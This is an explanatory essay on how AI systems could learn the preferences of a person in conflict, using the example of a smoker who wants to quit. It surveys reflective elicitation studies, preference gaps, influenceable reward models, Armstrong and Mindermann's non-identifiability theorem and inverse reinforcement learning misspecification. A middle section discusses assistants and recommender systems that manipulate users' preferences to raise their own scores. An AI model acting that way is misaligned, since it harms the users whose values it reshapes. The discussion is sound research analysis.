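In one study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched a simulated agent gather apples on a small grid, where each of four agents owned an orchard. The system picked a few varied examples, and participants explained whether the agent was respectful in each. The language model then guessed which features they were using, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others they might consider. Participants said whether these mattered to them and could revise their definition. The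 last question was about the example on which the system was least certain. A language model then used the whole conversation as context to judge new examples on the participant's behalf.

Participants labelled 50 more scenarios themselves to test the system. Its average accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for a similar system that collected explanations but did not prompt reflection. The 68 percent figure gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Small neural networks also scored 59 percent, even though they were trained on 30 labelled examples from each participant and the conversational system used only four.

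The second study asked nine people about dilemmas for a self-driving car. The system scored 65 percent with the reflective dialogue and 53 percent without it. But here a small neural network trained on a larger set of examples, 30 of each person's own answers, reached 79 percent.

These studies are small, and they used GPT-3.5, which was already old by 2025. The system's accuracy may have risen because it understood participants' values, or partly because it had helped to create them. Several participants said that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect, and they labelled the test scenarios after the conversation. Blair and colleagues regard these changes as evidence that reflection works. Researchers could test how much the suggestions matter by giving different people different suggestions, or the same ones in a different order, and checking whether their definitions diverge.

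### Predicting Ana's decision

To predict how Ana would settle her conflict, the AI needs evidence about how she has settled other conflicts. Thirty days of smoking records contain very little of this. It would be more useful to know whether she has given up something else she enjoyed, whose advice she asked, and whether she stood by the decision. Her recollections may be misleading. *Positive Illusions* (2005) followed graduating students through a year of looking for work and found that they overestimated how consistent their preferences had been. The AI should therefore rely more on what she said at the time than on what she remembers.

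Suppose the AI then simulates her reflection 1,000 times, varying the order of the considerations and whether she begins in the surgery or the bar. If 950 of the simulations end with a decision to quit, the AI has a good reason to leave cigarettes off the order. If only 550 do, the majority is weak evidence, because starting a few more simulations in the bar could have reversed it. The designer still has to choose how often each starting point occurs, just as the designer of a reward model has to choose the mix of comparisons. But here the AI can at least see when that choice affects the result.

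The designer must also specify what the AI is predicting. Ana may conclude after long thought that she should quit, and then smoke at the next party. An AI that acted on a forecast of her behaviour would buy the cigarettes, but it wouldn't if it acted on a forecast of her considered judgement. Preferring her judgement is a normative assumption, but many people would accept it. Since Sotala's model doesn't explain why people act against their higher-order desires, an AI that used it could correctly predict that Ana would decide to quit and still be unable to help her avoid smoking at the party.

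## The view that the person should settle the conflict

When simulations of Ana's reflection split almost evenly, the AI could leave the decision to her. An AI built on this view still has to notice that Ana is conflicted, which is part of Sotala's sixth requirement, but it doesn't have to predict how she will resolve the conflict.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two senses in which an AI might learn what a person wants. An ambitious value learner works out a person's preferences about the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing their goals after they die. It might take steps the person would never have chosen, if it judged that those steps served what they really want.

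A narrow value learner learns the goals behind the person's current tasks, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct their mistakes, but only those they would recognise as mistakes.

Much of what Ana might ask of an AI is narrow in this sense. The AI can find a course that fits around her job or compare the prices of nicotine gum without knowing whether she should smoke. Christiano thinks the ambitious aim is much harder, because it covers questions that people answer inconsistently. One of his examples is the question of which activities we really want to pursue and which we only enjoy in the moment. He doubts there is a unified notion of "what I want" in many such cases.

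Christiano also sees a problem with the narrow approach. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and we will want to use them, which requires far more than correcting obvious errors. But he thinks narrow value learning can do more than it first appears. People have some clear goals that an AI could pursue with all its ingenuity, such as staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. An AI could also remove errors from a person's deliberation without knowing where the deliberation should end. If Ana were weighing the cost of smoking, it could correct her arithmetic and leave the conclusion to her.

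### Neither better nor equal

Leaving the decision to Ana makes most sense if there is no answer yet for the AI to find. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is often the case, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference shows only that one option ranks above another, not why, so it is a poor guide to options the person has never considered.

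Tan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health and friendship, then tries to weigh those standards against each other in the current setting, and finally acts on the resulting ranking. The weighing may leave some options unranked. In their example, someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom might rank neither above the other without thinking them equally good. Tan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and a person with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

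A small improvement to one option shows how a gap in preferences differs from indifference. Suppose Ana rates quitting, and smoking with her friends, on health and company, but has no set rate for trading one off against the other. She prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one.

| Option | Health | Company | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 10 | 2 | 12 |
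| Smoke with friends | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Smoke with friends in a nicer bar | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Ana prefers the nicer bar to the old one, because it is better for company and no worse for her health. But she still doesn't prefer smoking there to quitting, since quitting is much better for her health. If she had been indifferent between quitting and smoking in the old bar, she would have preferred smoking in the nicer bar to quitting.

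An AI that adds the scores would start with a tie and order cigarettes as soon as her friends found a nicer bar. If quitting had a slightly higher score, a slightly bigger improvement would still change the result. A utility function can't represent the deadlock, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

A defender of utility functions might reply that gaps in a person's preferences can cost them money. Suppose the AI has ordered cigarettes for Ana at $9. It swaps them for nicotine gum, which she doesn't rank below cigarettes. It then swaps the gum for the same cigarettes at $10, since she doesn't rank those below gum. Each swap seems acceptable, but Ana is a dollar worse off. Tan and colleagues cite work showing that an agent can avoid this if it never accepts something worse than an option it has already turned down. The AI would refuse the $10 cigarettes, because it had given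 up the same ones at $9.

Tan and colleagues also object to a utility function that takes the setting as an input. Suppose an AI can earn 9 points by serving Ana well on an evening with friends and 6 by serving her well after a visit to the doctor. If it adds up points across settings, it gains by steering her towards evenings out. They suggest an AI that ranks outcomes only when they involve the same sequence of settings. It would do its best in whichever setting Ana was in and have no reason to prefer one setting to another. They admit it is unclear how to build such an AI at scale.

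Tan and colleagues accept a single function for limited tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, such as buying groceries. Ana may be willing to trade quality against price when she buys bread, but her cigarettes are on the same shopping list. An AI that does only narrow tasks can therefore still face a hard choice within one of them.

For an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life, they propose aiming at the ideal of a good assistant instead of the person's preferences. When the person faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps them make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It also recognises that someone's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it might try to dissuade a person who wants to hurt someone in anger. So it may side with Ana's values if they favour quitting and only a craving opposes them,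 but it should stay neutral if the conflict is between health and friendship and she values both. It therefore has to know which kind of conflict she has.

### What Ana pays attention to

One way to find out is to ask Ana for more than a ranking. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction. A person who ranks career above relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and the ranking doesn't show which. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that distinguish values from other motives and record how values support one another.

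In one such model, a value is something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, excluding anything that is only a means to an end. Edelman and colleagues describe a study in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. At first, some participants wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to considerations such as whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience.

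An assistant that interviewed Ana in this way might learn that by "health" she means being able to climb a hill without losing her breath, rather than living as long as possible. It might also learn that, on evenings out, she doesn't want to miss the conversation when her friends step outside to smoke. It could then suggest that she join them outside without smoking, an option that her scores for health and company would not reveal.

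Edelman and colleagues also describe how people can settle a conflict between values by finding a more comprehensive value that explains when each should come first. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for example, may find such a value in respect for the person they are talking to. An AI could suggest a value like this to Ana, but the value would settle her conflict only if she accepted it.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical. They warn that an assistant that serves every expressed wish will reinforce momentary impulses, while one that guesses at "true" values may project its own interpretation onto the user. Their proposal reduces both risks but doesn't make the assistant neutral. If the assistant doesn't count addictions as values, it sides against Ana's craving before she has decided anything. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would welcome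 that, but his willing addict would not.

### Preferences that the AI can change

The AI may also change the preferences it is waiting for Ana to settle. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but in a way her earlier self might have found horrifying.

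Carroll and colleagues model a person as having several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another, so the designer has to decide which reward function to use to evaluate each action. They compare eight ways of deciding and find that each can either encourage the AI to influence the person in undesirable ways or make it too cautious.

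Suppose Ana starts out wanting to quit smoking, and the AI has ten weeks to help her. If it orders cigarettes and reassures her about the risks, she becomes a contented smoker after the first week. While she wants to quit, she scores each week of reassurance at −10 and each week of help with quitting at +5. As a contented smoker, she scores reassurance at +10 and help with quitting at −5. Doing nothing scores 0 and leaves her wanting to quit.

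| Preferences used to score each week | Reassure her | Help her quit | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's in that week | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Ana's at the start | −100 | 50 | 0 |
| Ana's at the end | 100 | 50 | 0 |

An AI that judges each week by her preferences that week accepts −10 in the first week to gain 10 in each of the other nine. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have an objective much like this. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to using her preferences at the end, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

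Using Ana's initial preferences gives the most appealing answer here, but only because she began by wanting to quit. If she had begun as a contented smoker, the same rule would have required the AI to keep reassuring her, even if she later changed her mind. The rule also doesn't always discourage the AI from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would keep him writing poetry and make him miserable.

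They therefore propose a more cautious criterion, which they call unambiguous desirability. A plan π passes only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing) for every state of mind θ that the person could reach

where EU_θ is the plan's expected total score as judged from that state of mind. Reassuring Ana fails, because the Ana who wants to quit scores it at −100. Helping her quit also fails, because a contented Ana would score it at −50. This contented Ana would exist only if the AI had reassured her, but she still has a veto.

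Doing nothing always passes, because it is as good as itself from every state of mind. But Carroll and colleagues add a second condition: the AI may not choose a plan if another passing plan is better from one state of mind and at least as good from all the others. If both Anas would enjoy dinner with friends at a smoke-free restaurant, the AI should arrange that instead of doing nothing. The more the possible Anas disagree, the fewer plans pass, and sometimes doing nothing is the only one left.

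The model also cannot directly represent a person's preference about being influenced. Ana might welcome encouragement to quit but resent reassurance, whatever she wanted afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest using reward functions that score changes from one state of mind to another, so that Ana could object to how she became a contented smoker.

### Measuring and limiting the conflict

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran build on this model in *Constructive Alignment*. They accept that any AI which works closely with people will influence their preferences, so they set limits on the influence instead of giving every possible self a veto. They also divide a person's preferences into four layers:

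- **Short-term wants**, such as Ana's desire for a cigarette now.
- **Instrumental goals**, such as finishing the course.
- **Identity**, which includes lasting commitments and higher-order preferences about which motives should govern her actions.
- **Values**, such as health and friendship.

All four layers form part of a state that changes as Ana uses the AI. If xₜ is the state of the world at time t, θₜ her preferences and bₜ her beliefs, the next state follows the probabilities

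P(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here aₜ is what the AI does and mₜ is how it presents information and choices, which its designers largely control. Buying cigarettes may change what Ana wants next week, and so may the wording of the AI's question about buying them.

Kanwal and Tran then measure how far the layers disagree. They suggest several measures for different ways of representing preferences. If each layer gives a probability to each action, one option is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two layers with probabilities p and q, it is

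D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where m is the average of p and q for each action, and the sums run over the actions. D is 0 when the layers agree completely and 1 when they recommend entirely different actions.

Suppose Ana's short-term wants alone would lead her to smoke with probability 0.8, and her identity alone with probability 0.2. The average probability of each action is 0.5. The first sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28. The second sum has the same terms in reverse order, so D is also about 0.28.

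| Situation | Chance of smoking from wants | Chance of smoking from identity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| She stops caring whether she is a smoker | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| She becomes a contented smoker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Her craving fades | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The AI adds up the disagreement over time and must keep the total below a limit. It can give later conflict less weight. Thirty evenings at 0.28 come to about 8.3. If Ana's friends met somewhere smoke-free on half of them, only one action would be available on those evenings, so both layers would recommend it and the total would fall to about 4.2. A limit of 5 would allow the second plan but not the first.

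The layers stay separate instead of merging into one function. The AI still tries to raise an overall estimate of Ana's wellbeing, but it may choose only plans within the limits.

The measure has some odd consequences. The total includes conflict that Ana would have had without the AI, so a strict limit could rule out every plan, even doing nothing. This version compares only the actions that the layers recommend, so the disagreement is zero at the research station with no tobacco, however much Ana dislikes her craving. The AI can also reduce the disagreement to zero by making her a contented smoker, which is the danger Soares described.

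Kanwal and Tran's other limits are partly meant to prevent such manipulation. One limits how much Ana may regret the outcome, judged by her final preferences, but that doesn't help if she has become a contented smoker and regrets nothing. Another limits how much her preferences may differ from those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and how fast they may change. This could stop the AI from persuading her to be content with smoking. The AI also must not make her factual beliefs less accurate, so it couldn't reassure her with false claims about the risks.

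But a limit on influence could also prevent the AI from helping Ana quit smoking. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. The designer then has to decide whether Ana's smoking is an addiction that justifies more influence or a choice that doesn't. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the limits should be or which baseline to use.

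### What the published rules say

AI companies already need a policy for how their assistants handle such cases. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in *Claude's Constitution* how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave. They ask Claude to consider what a user immediately wants, the deeper goals behind the request, and the user's long-term flourishing. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and should not assume too much about what they "really" want.

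The document treats relying on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and can reasonably leave the work to Claude. That changes if they have said they want to improve their skills. By analogy, if Ana told Claude she wanted to quit smoking and later asked it to order cigarettes, Claude might mention her plan but would probably still order them.

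OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for ChatGPT, contains many defaults that users and developers can override. It treats misunderstanding a user's task as a safety risk. For example, an assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files. OpenAI has also said that its models should help users make their own best decisions, try to understand users' goals, and avoid steering them with an agenda. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI updated the document on 29 October 2026 with clearer guidance on topics including human intent, memory and personalisation.

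Both companies therefore want the person to decide, but their rules still require judgement. Claude has to predict what Ana would endorse on reflection, and she may reach different conclusions depending on where she starts. Edelman and colleagues criticise written principles of this kind for not explaining how they relate to one another. An AI told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or only explain the concepts. The rules also describe what the companies intend, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave that way.

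### Acting before Ana has decided

Suppose the weekly order closes on Friday and Ana hasn't made up her mind. The AI must include cigarettes or leave them out, and either choice favours one side of her conflict. Doing nothing also favours one side, because the cigarettes will arrive if she has a standing order and won't if she doesn't. Carroll and colleagues recognise that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and Kanwal and Tran argue that no design that structures people's choices is neutral.

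One reply is that Ana can choose the default without settling the conflict. The AI could ask what it should do in weeks when she hasn't decided. Her answer might also vary with the setting, but she might agree to a rule such as "only buy them if I ask that day" in both the surgery and the bar, because it doesn't commit her to being a smoker or to quitting.

If Ana gives no clear answer, the AI can compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose not ordering cigarettes she wanted is a loss of 1 point, because she has to walk to a shop, and ordering cigarettes she wanted kept out of the house is a loss of 3. If p is the probability that she wants them, not ordering them has an expected loss of p, and ordering them has an expected loss of 3(1 − p). The AI should order them only if p is above 75 percent. The designer still has to estimate the losses, which is a normative assumption,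 but a more modest one than deciding whether Ana should smoke.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that an uncertain AI should preserve the person's future options. That is sensible when a choice is hard to reverse, but it can work against people who want fewer options. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests, and Ana might ask for the same help with cigarettes. An AI that always kept Ana's options open would have to refuse that request, and so would favour whatever she wanted at the time of each later request.

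The AI could avoid some of these problems by asking more often, but Askell and colleagues say that checking in more than necessary makes an assistant annoying. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. If a friend doing Ana's shopping had noticed that she was trying to quit smoking, the friend might leave out the cigarettes, tell her so, and go back for them if she asked. Otherwise the friend would just buy the usual things.

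## Whether the structure can be learned from data

A friend who shops for Ana but leaves out the cigarettes has guessed that her smoking is a lapse rather than a settled choice. On every view so far, the AI must make a similar guess, if only to know when to ask her. If an AI could learn from enough data which of Ana's actions reflect her preferences and which are mistakes, designers would not have to build a theory of inner conflict into it.

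### Three Anas who behave alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner. The reward function R scores each action in each situation. The planner p turns those scores into a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation, so that

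p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The AI has to infer both p and the reward function R, but it observes only the person's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, so it could predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching longer.

Take two items from Ana's policy. She pays for the course on a calm afternoon, and three days later she smokes at a party. At least three pairs produce this behaviour:

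| | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational smoker | 1 point for paying for the course, 1 point for smoking at the party | takes whichever action scores highest |
| Tempted quitter | 4 points of pleasure from the cigarette, −6 points the next day | discounts the future hyperbolically |
| Rule-follower | 0 for everything | pays when she sees the course, smokes when someone offers |

The rational smoker may like having the course, perhaps because it pleases her family. The tempted quitter hopes the course will stop her from smoking, and then gives in. The rule-follower has no preferences. An AI would buy the smoker cigarettes if it took her for the rational smoker and keep them out of the house if it took her for the tempted quitter. If it took her for the rule-follower, it would have no reason to do anything for her.

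The general theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, we can define a planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it is given, so p(R) = π. For example, Ana might want only to collect stamps but have a planner that makes her smoke at parties.

This ambiguity is worse than those researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward changes neither a rational person's behaviour nor their ranking of outcomes, so it does no harm. Watching a rational person in many different environments can resolve other ambiguities, but watching Ana in more of them doesn't help, because a planner can produce any behaviour in any environment.

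The AI also can't avoid the risk of high regret by hedging between reward functions. Regret is how far the AI falls short of the best it could have done for the person. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that if the AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the maximum possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

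Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one. Sezener's design relies on this preference. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, written K, and consider three pairs that fit any policy but tell the AI nothing useful:

1. The reward is 0 for everything, and the planner always outputs π.
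2. The reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest-scoring action.
3. The reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the lowest-scoring action.

The first is the rule-follower and the second is the rational smoker. In the third, Ana hates everything she does and reliably does it.

All three are nearly as simple as any pair can be. To see why, start with the simplest pair that fits, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward function gives π. A short extra instruction, such as "score 1 for whatever π does", then turns π into one of the three useless pairs. If c is the length of the extra instructions,

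K(useless pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

The argument assumes a programming language in which those instructions are short. They are short in most languages, but someone could invent one in which the right answer is a single symbol.

Similarly, we can take the pair we would consider reasonable, reverse all its rewards, and reverse the planner so that it treats good as bad. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by very little. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes an Ana who wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation from one who wants to ruin her health and keeps failing.

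To complete their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann need the reasonable pair to be more complex than the useless ones. They give reasons to believe this but state it only as a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify every bias exactly, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and thinkers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one.

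These points show that the reasonable pair is complex, but any pair that produces human behaviour must be complex, because the behaviour is. The relevant question is whether a shorter pair produces the same behaviour. Suppose the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 200 bits. If the reasonable pair takes 1,001,000 bits, the useless pairs are at least 800 bits shorter, and a prior that halves with every bit gives the reasonable pair almost no weight. But if the reasonable pair is itself the simplest, the prior gives it the most weight. It would be surprising if the shortest description of a brain's behaviour divided neatly into wants and plans, so the conjecture is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

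Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the useless pairs. Neither does limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone, since one of the two is very simple in each useless pair. Requiring them to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but would still allow a mixture in which Ana follows a fixed rule in some situations and maximises a reward designed to fit her behaviour in the others.

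### Christiano's complete table

Christiano had argued for a similar conclusion in 2015, without the theorem. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and thinks that even this is wide open.

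The difficulty comes from wanting the AI to do better than the person. A perfectly accurate model of Ana would let the AI do exactly what she does, including smoking at the party. To improve on her choices, the AI needs a model of her mistakes, and Christiano calls that model "the main affair". Ordinary training can't produce it, because training rewards accurate predictions of her choices whether or not those choices are mistakes. Asking what the human brain is optimising doesn't help either, because the best answer is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what Ana asked for help with.

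Christiano accepts that a simple model of error is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it is good enough for designing a city or running a company. But even for a small task like buying Ana's cigarettes, the AI needs to know whether her smoking is a mistake.

### Speech, brains and shared judgement

Christiano's table already contains everything Ana would say, including that she wants to quit, so hearing her say it doesn't show whether she means it. The rational smoker tells her doctor she wants to quit because it makes the appointment more pleasant, and the rule-follower says it because that is her rule. To treat Ana's words as evidence of what she wants, the AI must assume that people usually mean what they say. That is a sensible normative assumption, but it doesn't determine which of her two conversations the AI should believe.

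Another problem with asking Ana which of her choices are mistakes is that her answer could depend on who last argued with her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people depart from the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

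Brain data could distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one very unlikely hand could beat. Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet and they compare cards. Two different calculations could explain her call. She may want the money, estimate her chance of winning from the cards, and call because it is above half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, estimate her chance of winning from his behaviour, and call because it is below half.

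Someone reading the two programs could tell which Alice was which if the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean, but brains have no such labels. In an exchange with Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of a brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without an additional function that maps brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases. A scan of Ana might well rule out the rule-follower by showing that she weighs options before she acts, but it wouldn't show whether the craving or the resistance to it is what she really wants.

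The third kind of evidence is that people often agree about what someone wants. Most people who knew about the course would think Ana was trying to quit but was tempted. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong adds that people use these assumptions to work out what others want, not to predict them better.

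An AI could learn the shared assumptions from the many judgements people have written about each other in novels, advice columns and court reports. This looks like the strongest of the three replies, because the theorem covers inference from behaviour, while these judgements already include opinions about which behaviour is a mistake. But the designer would still be choosing to trust them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so the AI may also have to choose whose judgements to use.

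### How accurate the assumptions must be

Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal assumptions would be enough and that data would supply the rest. Later work suggests that small errors in those assumptions can matter a lot.

For example, suppose the AI knows that a cigarette at a party gives Ana 4 points of pleasure, and sees that she would give up at most 1 point to have it. If she discounts the next day's harm, h, by the factor 1/(1 + k), then 4 − h/(1 + k) = 1, so h = 3(1 + k). The AI then subtracts the undiscounted harm, h, from the pleasure to decide whether the cigarette is good for her.

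| Assumed k | Inferred harm | Pleasure minus harm | AI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | +1 | buy |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | +0.1 | buy |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | −0.2 | don't buy |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | don't buy |

Her behaviour is the same in every row. Changing k from 0.3 to 0.4 reverses the decision, but her choice at the party is consistent with both values.

Skalse and Abate (2024) found, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward function. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error, while one that assumes people choose better actions more often than worse ones tolerates many kinds of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification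 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions under which each standard model becomes misleading, but also calls it practically impossible for a simple model to capture the real relationship between human preferences and behaviour.

Biases can also help the AI if it knows what they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) has an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the AI can't infer their preference from their route. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, so the AI can tell which one it is. But an AI that mistook the optimist for a rational person would conclude that the reward was worth the risk of falling in.

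### Learning the biases themselves

An AI that can't safely assume what biases people have might be able to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. They simulated six kinds of people, including short-sighted planners, overconfident planners, and naive and sophisticated hyperbolic planners, along with a noisier version of each kind. They used a neural network to model how these people planned, and measured how much of the available reward an AI would collect if it acted on the reward function it had inferred.

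The theorem shows that a person's rewards and way of planning can't both be learned without further assumptions, so each of the two methods added an assumption. In the first, the network initially learned how the person planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards. In the second, the network started as a perfect planner, and training then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

Learning a bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. The first method collected 89.5 percent of the possible reward on average, and the second 86.4 percent. The same network collected 79.7 percent when the researchers trained it to assume noisy rationality, and 67.0 percent when they trained it to assume perfect rationality.

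However, the network was an imperfect planner. For the perfectly rational person, an exact calculation collected 98.1 percent and the learning methods about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that they lost far more by using a network than they gained by learning the bias. Their full results are slightly more favorable to learning, because the exact calculation failed badly with several of the noisy people and averaged only 71.9 percent.

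They also left out the starting assumption and trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch. This version predicted people's behaviour best. For the perfectly rational person, it predicted 72 percent of moves on new grids, compared with 64 percent for the version that started as a perfect planner. But an AI acting on the rewards it inferred would have collected only 2.6 percent of what was available. The learned planner and rewards together fitted the behaviour even though the rewards did not match the preferences, which the theorem allows.

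Better networks have surely reduced the loss from imperfect planning since 2019, but they don't remove the need for a starting assumption. The experiment also gave each simulated person one fixed bias and, on each grid, a single set of rewards, so none of them had conflicting preferences like Ana's.

### The case against designed parts

Charlie Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, thought that Armstrong's agenda relied too much on human-designed parts. He compared it to image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features and reasoning steps that people could understand, but the approach that eventually worked used much larger models, far more computing power and almost no designed features. A large model might develop something like partial preferences and higher-order preferences by itself, or it might find better categories that nobody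 had thought of.

Steiner was especially doubtful about relying on people's own statements of how to combine their preferences. People often state principles that would be disastrous for an AI to carry out. A system with a good overall model of a person could recognise such a statement as a mistake, while one that collects answers to separate questions has less to check it against.

In the same post, Steiner himself objects to the simplest version of this idea. Human values appear only at a certain level of description, above biology and below population statistics. A system scored only on prediction is rewarded for moving to a more detailed level, where predictions are more accurate. In a comment, Steiner gives the example of wanting to stay healthy. Today, a description in terms of healthy organs might recommend the same actions as the ordinary idea of health. With better technology, the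 two could recommend different actions, since a person who wants to be healthy might be happy with mechanical organs. The network that Shah and colleagues trained from scratch failed in a related way, because it predicted behaviour best but inferred nearly worthless rewards.

A commenter replied that this is the ordinary problem of generalising beyond the training examples, which AI developers must solve anyway. The system could list every reasonable way of extending what it had learned, find cases where they give different answers, and ask the person about those. Steiner answered that generalising can mean several different tasks. Predicting more answers of the same kind is the easiest. Answering moral questions about situations unlike any in the training data is harder, and giving better answers than the people who supplied the data is harder still. No algorithm can do this last task from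 the data alone, because the data doesn't specify how to go beyond it.

Asking Ana about disputed cases is a good way to learn what she would say, and it would quickly show whether she likes cigarettes or company. It works less well when her answer depends on where she is. Steiner adds that people's wish to protect their self-image can make them say foolish things about remote situations.

### Values that explain other values

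Paul de Font-Reaulx defends built-in structure on different grounds. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) addresses the problem that people care about far more than they ever have the chance to show. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never met one and so has never revealed this by running away. We can still predict this aversion, even in a stranger, because a scorpion threatens other things that people value, such as their health.

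On this account, most of our values depend on more basic ones, together with our beliefs about what leads to what. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, we can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from that that she wants to avoid the flu. An ordinary utility function can give a number to each of these, but it can't record that she wants one because of the other. De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes that an AI calculate the value of an outcome o as

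V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the xᵢ are other things that o might affect. In its simple form, the impact on one of them is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

The first bracket is how much x matters to the person. The second is how much more likely they think o makes it.

Say Ana values the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 points. Good company is worth 10 points to her, and she thinks smoking with her friends raises her chance of it from 50 to 80 percent, which adds 3. Serious illness is worth −40, and she thinks smoking raises the risk from 10 to 20 percent, which subtracts 4. The total is +1, so she smokes. If her friends all quit, smoking would no longer bring her company, and the total would fall to −2. An AI that knew her reasons could predict this without having seen her with friends who didn't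 smoke. An AI that had learned only that cigarettes on evenings out are worth +1 to her would keep buying them for her after her friends quit.

The formula can also represent an objection to the craving itself. At the research station with no tobacco, Ana's craving affects nothing else, so every impact term is zero and only r(craving) remains.

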